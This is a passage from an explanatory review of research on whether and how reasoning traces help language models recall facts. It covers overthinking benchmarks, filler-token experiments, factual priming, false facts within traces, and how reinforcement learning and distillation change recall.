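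The multi-step questions probably explain some of the remaining difference, since Zhao's models also gained more on FRAMES than on SimpleQA. The small models don't explain it, because the experiment on thinking length used the largest model. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did score up to 10 points higher than the original chat models in this study, but that gain came from training on reasoning traces.

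The reported 2–8% also covers repeated sampling, where the researchers asked the same question up to 16 times. The share of questions with at least one right answer rose steadily, as it nearly always does with more attempts. Majority voting did best with two samples and got worse after that, but the scoring rule probably created this peak. Two different answers always tie, and the researchers counted a tie as correct, so only one of the two had to be right.

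The study's more useful result came from giving R1 and QwQ-32B relevant links from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as connections between people, places and things. R1's accuracy on the training questions rose from 54% to 70%, while its traces shrank from 1,452 tokens to 722. The comparison is not exact, because the set with added facts had about a fifth fewer questions, but the gain is large. The later version of the paper, *Follow the Path* (2026), emphasizes this approach and reports considerable improvements on questions that require three or more links.

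### Easy questions

For a question that almost any model can answer, long thinking mostly adds time and expense. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 models on 1,327 simple general questions and 133 easy mathematics problems. One question asks how many centimetres long a one-metre steel rod is. Qwen3-8B averaged 1,588 thinking tokens per question.

The benchmark gives less credit for a right answer the longer the model thinks. A right answer after 300 tokens of thinking earns 0.7 points, and one after 1,000 or more earns nothing. Qwen3-8B got more questions right with thinking on, but its score was 16.3, compared with 95.8 with thinking off.

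Aggarwal and colleagues say that thinking models often overthink simple questions without improving performance. Their results for hybrid models are slightly more favourable to thinking.

| Model | Accuracy, thinking off | Accuracy, thinking on | Thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.0% | 93.8% | 1,519 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.9% | 98.1% | 1,588 |
| Qwen3-235B | 96.9% | 98.3% | 1,632 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.4% | 99.3% | 706 |

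All four did better with thinking, and Claude's error rate fell from 2.6% to 0.7%. The way the researchers chose the general questions also left little room for improvement. Llama-4-Maverick, a chat model, wrote each question with its answer, then answered it eight more times, and the researchers kept the question only if all eight answers matched. Because a chat model reliably gets these questions right, the test can measure wasted effort but not how much thinking helps on harder facts.

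The number of tokens used is also a poor predictor of accuracy across models. The reasoning model gpt-oss-120B answered 97.1% of questions correctly with 154 tokens per question, while Mistral's Magistral Small got 95.7% with 3,303.

### Right answers that don't last

Wang and colleagues switched thinking on and off and found that it can turn a right direct answer into a wrong one. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, looked for the same change within a single trace. They cut each trace at every line break, added a sentence that made the model answer immediately, and recorded whether the answer was right. They called it harmful overthinking when the model was right at some point but wrong at the end.

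Most of the tests involved images, but two used only text. On one of these, GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that requires both knowledge and reasoning, a Qwen3 model got 37.0% right with no thinking and 55.8% with its normal thinking. It would have got 77.9% if it had stopped each time at the first point where it had the right answer.

That last figure is hard to interpret, because stopping there requires knowing the right answer. GPQA questions have four options, and an average Qwen3 trace had about 125 places to stop. A model that made just five independent random guesses would hit the right answer at least once 76% of the time (1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.76). So some of the "lost" answers were probably lucky guesses that the model was right to reconsider.

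Lucky guesses can't explain every case in which a model reaches the right answer and then changes to a wrong one. Qwen3 did this on a third of the AIME problems, where a lucky guess is unlikely because answers are whole numbers up to 999. In the image tests, it happened more often on open-ended questions (24%) than on multiple-choice questions (11%), the reverse of what we would expect from lucky guessing.

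Finding the ideal stopping point requires knowing the right answer, so the researchers also tried stopping the models once their answer had stayed the same for several steps. On the image tests, average accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3% when the models stopped after five unchanged steps, and to 63.2% after two. The models also reached the right answer and then lost it more often, on 18.4% of questions when they stopped after five unchanged steps and 14.1% after two, compared with 10.1% without early stopping. Caldarella and colleagues suggest that stopping early may sometimes keep a model from recovering from a mistake.

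*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks on which longer thinking lowers accuracy. In one, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant material such as a 61% probability that they are particular varieties, and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no thinking, but was right only 85–90% of the time when it thought for longer. The researchers designed these tasks to expose failures, and the tasks require no obscure knowledge. On standard arithmetic tests, including GSM8K, accuracy stayed high as thinking grew longer.

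Their results for DeepSeek-R1 also show how easily researchers can confuse cause and effect. They sampled five responses to each question and sorted them by length. On the prompts with the most distractions, accuracy fell from 70% for the shortest responses to 30% for the longest. When they instead told R1 to use a larger thinking budget, it wrote more but its accuracy didn't fall. So in the sorted responses, R1 may have written more because it was already going wrong. The same problem affects factual questions. In Aijaz's study, gpt-oss-120B wrote an average of 412 reasoning tokens for Arabic questions whose answers it didn't know and 210 for those it did, so its longest traces would contain more wrong answers even if length did no harm.

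## How a reasoning trace helps a model recall a fact

Models often answer questions such as who wrote a particular book better when they think first, even though these questions have no steps to work through. *Thinking to Recall*, a paper by researchers at Google, the Technion and Tel Aviv University, provides the best evidence of why. It found that extra tokens give a model more computation before it answers, and that writing down related facts makes the right answer easier to produce. Relying on related facts is risky, though, because the model can get them wrong.

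### A hundred attempts at each question

The researchers ran Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off. They used the 1,000 questions of SimpleQA-Verified and another 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which makes questions by putting names into templates. The four templates they chose ask who wrote a work, who someone is married to, which company makes a product and which label represents a musician. Each template has many possible answers, so guessing rarely works.

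The researchers sampled up to 100 answers per question, with and without reasoning, and calculated pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both tests, and the gap often widened as k grew. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, reasoning nearly doubled the score.

Results at large values of k distinguish between two ways reasoning could help. Suppose reasoning only made fairly likely answers more likely, for example by raising the chance of a right answer from 5% to 20%. The model would then almost certainly find the answer within 100 attempts in either mode (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ is over 99%), and the gap between the modes would close. The gap stayed open, so reasoning must have produced right answers that the models almost never gave without it.

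The Qwen result is less clear than the others because the researchers used the recommended sampling settings, which differ between the modes. The model chose each token from the most likely ones that together made up 80% of the probability with reasoning off, and 95% with reasoning on. A right answer that starts with an unlikely token could therefore be possible with reasoning on but impossible with it off, however many times the model tried. Gemini 2.5 Flash had identical settings in both modes and still gained from reasoning, so the settings can't explain the whole effect.

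To summarise each curve in one number, the researchers defined a measure of reasoning effectiveness, Ω. It is a weighted average of the relative improvement in pass@k, with more weight on larger k:

g(k) = (pass@k with reasoning − pass@k without) / pass@k without

Ω(N) = [1·g(1) + 2·g(2) + … + N·g(N)] / (1 + 2 + … + N)

If reasoning improved pass@1 by 20% and pass@2 by 50%, Ω(2) would be (20 + 2 × 50)/3 = 40%. The researchers used N = 100, so about three quarters of the weight goes to pass@k with k above 50, and pass@1 gets only 1/5,050. Ω therefore measures what a model can produce and has little to do with its everyday accuracy.

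Ω was higher for the weaker models, which the researchers take as a sign that those models use their stored knowledge less effectively. Some of the difference comes from the formula, which counts a rise from 10% to 20% as a 100% increase but a rise from 50% to 60% as only 20%.

On SimpleQA-Verified, reasoning didn't clearly help more on complex questions, those labeled as taking several steps or requiring reasoning, than on simple ones. The two groups' confidence intervals for Ω overlapped, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro the interval for complex questions included zero. But 903 of the 1,000 questions have a single step, so the complex group was small and its results were imprecise. The comparison can't rule out a larger benefit for complex questions, which Zhao and colleagues' results on FRAMES would suggest. Simple questions also benefited, so breaking a problem into parts can't be the main reason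 for the gains here.

### Filler in place of thought

To test whether extra computation alone helps, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning trace with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original trace, and then had the model answer. The table shows the model's accuracy with a single answer.

| | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 20.6% | 45.7% |
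| Repeated filler | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Normal reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |

Meaningless text can help because it lets the model do more computation before it answers. Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much a model can compute if it must answer at once. Every extra token adds another pass through those layers, and later tokens can use the results computed at earlier ones, whatever the words mean. The researchers call this a computational buffer.

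Reasoning mode itself might also improve Gemini's answers, perhaps because Gemini had more training in that mode. To check, the researchers compared the repeated trace with one that had "Let me think." only once. The repeated trace did consistently better, and the two differed only in length, so the extra computation helps. Some of the repeated trace's 5.6-point gain over having reasoning off could still come from the mode.

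For example, Gemini was asked when Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. It answered 2019 without reasoning and 2018, the correct year, with reasoning. Yet its reasoning trace contained only a restatement of the question and a plan for a web search that the model couldn't run. Gemini also answered 2018 with the long filler, but not with the single sentence. This one example is weak evidence, because a model choosing between neighbouring years may switch by chance.

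On SimpleQA-Verified, adding filler improved performance until the input was about 2,048 tokens long, but performance then fell at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens. At every length, Ω stayed below its value for normal reasoning.

The researchers conclude that reasoning helps mostly through recalled facts and less through the buffer. That may be true over many attempts, but the table suggests that filler provides most of the gain in accuracy for a single answer. The figures for normal reasoning leave out 25 questions on one test and 39 on the other. Even if the model had answered all of those correctly, filler would still account for more than 60% of the gain on both tests.

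Other studies of filler disagree. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that filler raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 54% to 72% on questions like "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" The benefit faded with very long filler, and one other large model showed no gain on addition. Filler may have helped more with the arithmetic than with the recall. When DeepSeek-V3 had to recall two numbers and add them but got the sum wrong, its internal states still contained both numbers.

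*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026) found no such benefit in mathematics. Wang and Reid wrote short and long versions of the same reasoning, hid the numbers, and had models complete the answer. The long versions usually raised accuracy by 1–4 points, but on arithmetic problems, filler of the same length produced none of that gain. The difference is likely because a mathematical answer depends on intermediate results, which filler doesn't supply, whereas a model recalling one fact may need only more computation.

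### The recalled facts on their own

When Gemini thinks about a simple factual question, it rarely writes a derivation. It lists candidate answers, plans searches and recalls related facts. The researchers suspected that the related facts help in the way that thinking of one concept makes related ones easier for a person to remember, and they named this factual priming. They tested it in four steps:

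1. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the concrete facts from a reasoning trace.
2. Gemini 2.5 Flash removed any that only repeated the question.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro removed statements that gave away the right answer or the answer the model had chosen.
4. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the question again, using only the remaining list.

The list either replaced the reasoning trace or was included in the prompt with reasoning off. With reasoning off, it still recovered most of the gain in pass@k. It worked better in place of the trace, where it matched normal reasoning on EntityQuestions with far fewer tokens. Filler of the same length did considerably worse in both versions, so the benefit came from the facts and not just the added text.

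In their main example, the researchers asked Gemini for the tenth king of Nepal. Without reasoning, it answered Jitari Malla. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. The researchers then took the facts from that reasoning, removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth king, and gave Gemini the rest, including the first nine kings, with reasoning switched off. Gemini again answered Birendra. When given filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

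The Nepal example shows how a list can lead to an answer, but finding the tenth king takes counting as well as recall. With a numbered list of the first nine, the model doesn't have to count, and it can rule out nine wrong answers. A question about who wrote a book has no such sequence to continue, so the EntityQuestions result is better evidence for priming.

The filter could also leave the answer's name in the list, as long as no statement linked it to the question. In a stricter test, the researchers removed every fact that mentioned the answer. The remaining facts helped less, but still much more than filler did. So related facts help even when the answer's name is missing, and seeing the name adds to the benefit.

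In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the right answer appeared in 76% of Qwen3-14B's reasoning traces on TriviaQA. The model answered correctly after 89% of those traces and only 20% of the others. This comparison is partly circular, because a model that has already found the answer will tend to write it down.

A more informative comparison is with a second version of the model, which they fine-tuned from the same base and which was 2.4 points more accurate. 94% of the difference came from the right answer appearing in more of the second version's traces. Once the answer had appeared, both versions were right equally often, so the difficulty was in recalling the fact.

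A small cue can be enough for a model to recall a fact. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open-weight models the first token of the right answer and let them finish it. On English questions whose answers had at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. Giving the models a random first token instead made all of them less accurate.

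This cue comes from the answer key, unlike facts a model recalls itself, so it could just make guessing easier. But the models could also solve most of the corrected questions in some of their own reasoning attempts, which suggests that they had stored the answers. The cue corrected about two thirds of errors when the model had ranked the right token second to fifth, and under a third when the token ranked below the top thousand. In many cases, then, a reasoning trace may only have to change a close decision about how the answer starts. But when Sok and colleagues searched over possible first characters without the answer key, accuracy improved little, because the models preferred their own wrong start.

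Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to train this kind of priming in *From Storage to Access*. They trained models to take a question and a few incomplete facts from a search, then write the missing connections for a second, unchanged model to use. On three tests of single facts, the facts these models wrote raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy from 33.8% to 37.6%, but the original model reached 38.7% by thinking normally. On the three multi-step tests it had trained for, the method reached 33.2%, against 26.1% for normal thinking. For simple recall, normal thinking may already provide most of what this method offers.

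### When a recalled fact is false

*Thinking to Recall* tested whether false facts in a trace lead to wrong answers. For each question, the study took 100 traces from Gemini 2.5 Flash and had a second copy of the model check each fact extracted from them with web search. It called a trace clean if all its facts were right and hallucinated if at least one was wrong. It dropped traces that had no facts or that the checker couldn't verify.

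| Final answer correct | Clean traces | Traces with a false fact |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Some of this gap must come from question difficulty, since a model that knows little about a subject will make more mistakes in both the trace and the answer. The researchers therefore compared clean and hallucinated traces for the same question, using only questions with at least ten of each. They fitted a line to the success rate of the hallucinated traces plotted against that of the clean ones, and found a slope of 0.84 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions. They read a slope below 1 as evidence that false facts in the trace lower accuracy even when difficulty is the same.

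The slope is weaker evidence than it looks, because random error in the clean rates also flattens the line. Suppose false facts had no effect and the questions' true success rates were spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The variance of the true rates would be 1/12. With ten clean traces per question, random error would add 1/60 to the variance of the measured rates. An ordinary regression line would then have a slope of (1/12)/(1/12 + 1/60), or about 0.83, instead of 1. With 50 clean traces per question, the slope would be about 0.96. The average difference between the two rates would be a better measure, because random error doesn't bias it.

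The checker could also have widened the gap. It was instructed to mark a fact as incorrect if it found no supporting evidence, so it may have rejected true but obscure facts. The researchers checked ten "correct" and ten "incorrect" labels by hand and agreed with all of them. That is reassuring, but the sample is small. If a quarter of the "incorrect" labels were mistaken, a check of ten would still find no mistakes about 6% of the time.

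Even if traces with a false fact lead to wrong answers more often than other traces for the same question, that wouldn't prove the false fact caused the wrong answer. A bad start to the trace may cause both. Researchers could test this by correcting one false fact in a trace, leaving the rest unchanged, and having the model answer again.

Some evidence suggests that the trace itself causes factual mistakes. According to *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026), models often state something false in the middle of their reasoning but get the same fact right when asked about it separately, so those mistakes can't be due to missing knowledge. Wang and colleagues found the same kind of failure in final answers. A false statement may also make a wrong guess seem better supported, which would fit the confirmation bias that Zhao and colleagues suspected in long traces.

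### Choosing traces with correct facts

If clean traces give better answers, a system could generate several traces and keep the clean ones. The researchers estimated the benefit of this using the 100 traces they already had for each question.

| Traces kept | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Those that recall facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Those whose facts are all correct | 31.3% | 59.8% |

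These results come from a simulation, not a working system. For each question, the researchers calculated how often a random trace from each group gave the right answer. They left out questions for which any group had no traces, but a real system would have to answer those too.

The full gain also depends on web search, which a closed-book test doesn't allow. A system that can search for every fact in a trace could usually search for the answer instead. Selecting traces that contain facts, as in the middle row, requires no search and achieves about two thirds of the improvement on SimpleQA-Verified and half of it on EntityQuestions. The researchers suggest that developers could build the same preference into training by rewarding traces whose facts have support. Search would then be needed only during training.

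### What a user sees

A large gain at pass@100 can make little difference to someone who reads one answer. If reasoning raises the chance of a right answer from 0.3% to 1%, pass@100 rises from 26% to 63%, but a single answer is still wrong 99% of the time. Qwen3-32B may be close to this case. Reasoning nearly doubled its pass@k on SimpleQA-Verified but added less than 1 point to its single-answer accuracy in Yao and colleagues' SimpleQA test. Gemini 2.5 Flash's single-answer accuracy rose much more, by about 7 points on SimpleQA-Verified and 11 on EntityQuestions.

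Picking the right answer from many attempts is difficult. Xi and colleagues sampled 32 answers per question from Qwen3-14B on SimpleQA-Verified. At least one was right for 24.6% of the questions, but the most common answer was right for only 7.7%. They also trained a classifier to choose the most promising answer based on the model's internal state, and its choices were right for 7.4%. The classifier was good at predicting which questions the model could answer, but poor at identifying the right answer among several to the same question.

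Lucky guesses also count towards pass@100, so reasoning could raise the score just by making guesses more varied. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* rules this out as the main reason that thinking improves recall in newer models. Reasoning also helped on EntityQuestions, where answers are much harder to guess.

The two causes, computation and priming, have had less testing than the overall benefit. *Thinking to Recall* ran the filler and fact-list experiments only on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, and still covered only its original three models when Google published a summary in June 2026. Thinking also helps Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 recall facts, but those results don't show how much each cause contributes. The benefit may shrink as models get better at direct recall, as the lower Ω of the stronger models suggests, but it could also grow with better training. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access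 in Reasoning Language Models* concludes that reasoning models don't produce their best reasoning for recall by default, and that the most useful trace is the one that brings out the stored fact, even if it doesn't look like an argument.

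## What training for reasoning changes

Reinforcement learning on some factual questions improves a model's answers to unrelated ones. The training can't have supplied those answers, so the model must be making better use of facts it already stored, or guessing better. The gains are small for obscure facts. It is unclear how often training lets the model produce facts it never could before, and how often it only makes occasional right answers more frequent.

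The best evidence on what training for reasoning changes comes from experiments that train copies of one model in different ways. Released models have too many other differences in their training to isolate the effect, and switching reasoning on and off in one model leaves its training unchanged.

### Learning from unfamiliar facts

Zhang and colleagues trained the chat form of Qwen3-8B on facts it had probably never seen, then tested it on common facts that it had failed to produce. Alibaba hasn't published Qwen3's pretraining text, so the researchers used Dolma, an open collection of pretraining text, as a stand-in. For 5,000 PopQA questions, they counted how often the subject and the answer appear within 100 tokens of each other in Dolma. They then asked the model the rarest and the most common questions three times each and kept those it got wrong every time. That gave them two sets:

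- The 731 training questions have answers that never appear near the subject in Dolma. They ask for the director, screenwriter, producer, author or genre of a work.
- The 208 test questions have answers that appear near the subject more than 100 times. About half ask for a composer, and the rest ask for such things as a person's father or a country's capital.

After reinforcement learning on the training questions, the model got 21 of the test questions right, or 10.1%. After supervised fine-tuning, which shows the model each question with its answer, it got 2 right, or 0.96%. On its own version of the test, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 7.05% after reinforcement learning and 0.64% after supervised fine-tuning.

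The model's starting score was 0% because the researchers selected questions that it had failed. A model that gets a question right one time in five will fail three times in a row 51% of the time (0.8³), so the test set probably includes some facts that the model could already produce occasionally. The least effective training methods in the study scored 1–3%, which is roughly what the model might have scored on another try without training. The true gain may therefore be nearer 7–9 points than 10. With 208 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the final score runs from about 7% to 15%.

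The training reward also gave full credit if an accepted answer appeared anywhere in the response, so a model can earn it by naming several candidates. If the researchers scored the test in the same way, some of the 21 answers marked right could be lists of guesses.

The model made 16 attempts at each training question about facts described as "never seen", and it learns nothing from a question if all 16 are wrong. So it must have learned from questions that it sometimes got right, either because the answer was easy to guess (161 of the questions ask for a genre) or because Qwen's pretraining text contained facts that Dolma lacks. "Never seen" is therefore a loose description, but the main result depends only on the test facts being absent from the training.

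A bigger limitation is that the experiment used factual questions for training, whereas developers train reasoning models largely on mathematics and code. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can improve recall, but not that DeepSeek-R1's training did.

### Practice on fresh answers

Zhang and colleagues also tried to find out which part of reinforcement learning helps. They kept the questions and main settings the same but changed where the training examples came from.

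| Training method | Source of the examples | Test questions right |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Supplied answers | 0.96% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own right answers | Sampled once, before training | 2.40% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own right answers | Sampled again for every batch | 9.62% |
| Reinforcement learning | Sampled once, before training | 3.37% |
| Reinforcement learning | Sampled again for each pass through the questions | 7.69% |
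| Reinforcement learning | Sampled again before every update | 10.1% |

Most of the gain came from refreshing the examples, which added 7.2 points to fine-tuning on right answers (95% interval 3.4 to 11.5). Reinforcement learning also pushes the model away from its wrong answers, but this made little difference. The best scores from the two methods differed by a single question.

A likely explanation is that a fixed set of examples contains only what the model could produce at the start. As the model improves, it gets some questions right that it used to get wrong, and fresh sampling adds those answers to the training data. Ordinary fine-tuning can apparently do nearly as well as reinforcement learning if researchers keep repeating it on the model's latest answers.

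### Questions and facts inside the network

To see what post-training changes inside a model, Zhang and colleagues compared the internal states of Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, with those of its chat, reasoning and distilled versions. For each of 100 medical codes, they gave the models a question ("What is the description of the medical code 87.15 in ICD9PROC?") and a statement that included the answer ("contrast radiogram of sinus"). They recorded the internal state, a list of numbers that represents the text so far, at the last token in each of the 64 layers.

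They compared these lists using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The chat model stayed close to the base model, with an average similarity of 0.966 for questions and 0.976 for statements. The distilled model moved further away, to 0.808 and 0.892. The questions changed more than the statements in all three versions. The researchers conclude that post-training mainly changes how a model processes a question and leaves its stored facts intact.

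This fits the training experiment, but it is weak evidence on its own. The statement contains the answer, so the model doesn't have to retrieve it. Two models could have similar internal states while reading the statement even if one of them had forgotten what the code means. The chat model shows the same pattern, and its difference between questions and statements is only 0.01, so the pattern can't explain why the reasoning model recalls more. Running WikiProfile's storage questions before and after training would be a more direct test.

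### Imitating a better model

Distillation seems to improve recall less than reinforcement learning does. With the direct prompt, the distilled version of Qwen2.5-32B got 37.5% of medical codes right, about the same as the chat version (37.9%) and well below the reasoning version (48.2%). With the structured prompt, which instructed the models to work through the code system, the distilled version got 44.7% right, below both the chat version (46.9%) and the reasoning version (50.5%).

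Zhang and colleagues argue that the distilled model learned to imitate the style of R1's reasoning without learning to search its own memory. To identify code 81.36, R1 went from group 81 to 81.3 and then to the full code, while the distilled model often stopped at the first digits or skipped the hierarchy. In the 40 wrong answers they read, it usually kept its first guess, but in 20% it switched between candidates and gave a wrong one.

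They read only the distilled model's mistakes, so it isn't clear that the reasoning model's mistakes look any different. Size could also explain the poor result, since R1 has about 20 times as many parameters as the distilled model and has probably stored many more codes. Training a small model to imitate a trace full of facts it never stored may teach it to make claims it has no stored facts to support.

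### Training on trivia

In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt avoided the size problem by having a model learn from its own traces. They first measured how well four reasoning models already used their knowledge. The table compares the models' results with reasoning off, with reasoning on, and with "think step-by-step" also added to the prompt. Natural Questions consists of Google searches, and MATH of competition problems.

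| Model | Setting | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Off | 45.2% | 24.6% | 25.9% |
| | On | 60.1% | 30.7% | 80.9% |
| | On, step by step | 61.2% | 32.0% | 80.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Off | 41.4% | 23.1% | 71.6% |
| | On | 55.1% | 28.0% | 85.8% |
| | On, step by step | 56.1% | 28.7% | 84.8% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5B | Off | 11.8% | 6.8% | 65.5% |
| | On | 12.7% | 7.4% | 64.9% |
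| | On, step by step | 12.8% | 7.6% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 90.8% | 57.0% | 90.4% |
| | On, step by step | 91.5% | 58.1% | 91.6% |

Reasoning raised recall by 5–15 points in the two larger open models and by less than a point in the small distilled one. With reasoning off, Olmo still got 72% on MATH, probably by working through the problems in its visible answers, so the true effect of reasoning on recall may be greater.

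The extra instruction raised recall in all four models by an average of 0.8 points. It slightly lowered the three open models' scores on MATH, which fits Ma and Hewitt's view that models already reason well in math. But GPT-5.2 gained 1.2 points on MATH, more than it gained on either factual test.

Ma and Hewitt then trained gpt-oss-20b on TriviaQA with reinforcement learning. The model made eight attempts at each question. An exact answer earned 1 point, a longer answer that contained the right one earned half a point, and a badly formatted response lost a tenth of a point. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on traces the original model had written when it answered correctly.

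| Test | Before training | Fine-tuned on its own correct traces | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1% | 63.8% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 30.7% | 31.5% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA | 25.5% | 26.0% | 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 3.5% | 4.0% | 4.1% |

For these scores, a second model picks out the one answer that each response gives most confidently, so a model can't gain credit by listing guesses. Requiring an exact match with the answer key makes the training look far more effective. On TriviaQA, the share of exact matches rose by 27.1 points, but the score in the table rose by only 9.9. Most of the 27.1-point gain came from the model learning to give a short answer in the expected form.

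The gain on SimpleQA was only 0.6 points and wasn't statistically significant. Training removed about a quarter of the errors on TriviaQA and less than 1% of those on SimpleQA. This would make sense if a 20-billion-parameter model stores many of the facts in TriviaQA but few of those in SimpleQA. But the model also trained on questions of the TriviaQA kind, so part of its 9.9-point gain there may be specific to that test. Its 4.2-point gain on Natural Questions is a fairer measure of how much its recall improved in general.

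Plain supervised fine-tuning lowered accuracy. When Ma and Hewitt trained the model to answer TriviaQA questions with a short filler phrase in place of reasoning, it got about 26% right, compared with 45% before this training with its reasoning switched off. Zhang and colleagues' supervised model also did badly, so training a model on questions and answers alone seems to be a poor way to improve its recall of other facts.

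Training improved the answers without visibly improving the reasoning. Traces on TriviaQA grew from 94 tokens to 107 on average, and in many cases the trained model reached the right name sooner. The original model attributed *Plain Tales from the Hills* to "Abdul Hamid" after several hesitant lines, whereas the trained model wrote "Answer: Rudyard Kipling" and stopped. Here training seems to have changed which name the model produced first, not how it searched for the name.

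### Reasoning training by type of task

In *Scale or Reason?*, a revised version of *When Does Reasoning Matter?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) kept the training prompts the same and varied only whether the answers included reasoning. They gave the prompts to the largest original Qwen3 model twice, once with reasoning off and once with it on. They then trained one set of Qwen2.5 base models on the direct answers and another on the answers with reasoning traces.

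They did this with 1.3 million general prompts and separately with 300,000 mathematics prompts. The closest thing to a knowledge test was a group of three general multiple-choice tests covering everyday science, miscellaneous facts and common sense. In the table, each arrow runs from training on direct answers to training on reasoning.

| Model size | General multiple choice, general training | General multiple choice, mathematics training | Open-ended mathematics, general training |
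|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.6% → 43.5% | 45.7% → 30.8% | 17.7% → 22.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 65.2% → 65.0% | 62.9% → 54.8% | 24.1% → 43.7% |
| 3 billion | 72.0% → 75.6% | 70.0% → 69.5% | 39.9% → 55.4% |
| 7 billion | 79.1% → 84.2% | 76.5% → 83.2% | 45.0% → 66.3% |
| 14 billion | 82.3% → 90.4% | 81.5% → 90.3% | 53.6% → 74.7% |

Reasoning training raised scores more in mathematics than on the general questions at every model size, partly because the general scores had less room to improve. It removed about 46% of the errors on both kinds of test in the 14-billion-parameter model, but in the 7-billion-parameter model it removed 39% of the errors in mathematics and 24% on the general questions.

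The middle column is the most relevant to ordinary reasoning models. Training models to reason only about mathematics made the smallest ones much worse at general questions and the larger ones better. Training on direct answers to the same prompts did much less damage, so Boizard and colleagues attribute the losses to the reasoning format rather than to mathematics. Model size may therefore explain some of the losses that Yao and colleagues found in small distilled models.

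These tests involve little hard recall, and the models could answer by elimination. The general open-ended tests are even less useful here, because two of the three supply a passage to read and the other measures how well a model follows instructions. The study used distillation throughout, so its results may not apply to models trained with reinforcement learning.

These gains take more computation in both training and use, because the reasoning traces were 5 to 20 times as long as direct answers. On the general multiple-choice tests, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on direct answers did about as well as a 3-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning, and it took a fifth of the computation to train.

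### Rewarding factual accuracy

A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else encourages guessing, because even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer. If a wrong answer instead scores −1 and declining scores 0, a guess with probability p of being right scores 2p − 1 on average, so guessing is better than declining only when p is above one half. Training with the first reward can raise both accuracy and the number of wrong answers.

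Some researchers therefore make factual accuracy an explicit aim. Ying and colleagues class *KnowRL* (2026) and *TruthRL* (2025) as methods that combine better access to knowledge with another goal, such as factuality.

Their own priming method, which rewards a model when the facts it writes lead a second model to the right answer, also worked without facts from a search. On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require combining several facts, it raised the closed-book accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 24.2% to 30.0%. Further training in ordinary reasoning raised it only to 30.1%.

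However, the reward doesn't depend on whether the facts are true, so a false statement earns full credit if it leads to the right answer. Ying and colleagues report that over 80% of the facts their models added came from the models' own weights, but they counted any fact that a judge couldn't derive from the supplied material, which would include invented ones.

### Does RLVR extend what a base model can do?

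There is a similar dispute about reasoning itself. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR using pass@k. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version with 128 attempts.

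Suppose a base model solves one problem on 10% of attempts and another on 2%, and training raises the first to 80% but lowers the second to zero. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 6% to 40%. With 256 attempts, however, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model solves only one.

Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve. On the 2024 AIME, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved. The same pattern appeared in mathematics problems with images and in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 beat its base model at every k, which suggests that it had learned new methods from its teacher. This is compatible with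 Zhang and colleagues' poor results for distillation on medical codes, because a method for solving equations applies to many problems, whereas the meaning of one code reveals little about the others.

A model with hundreds of attempts may reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues checked solutions by hand for some of the problems that the models rarely solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On the AIME, it had one for five of the six they could judge.

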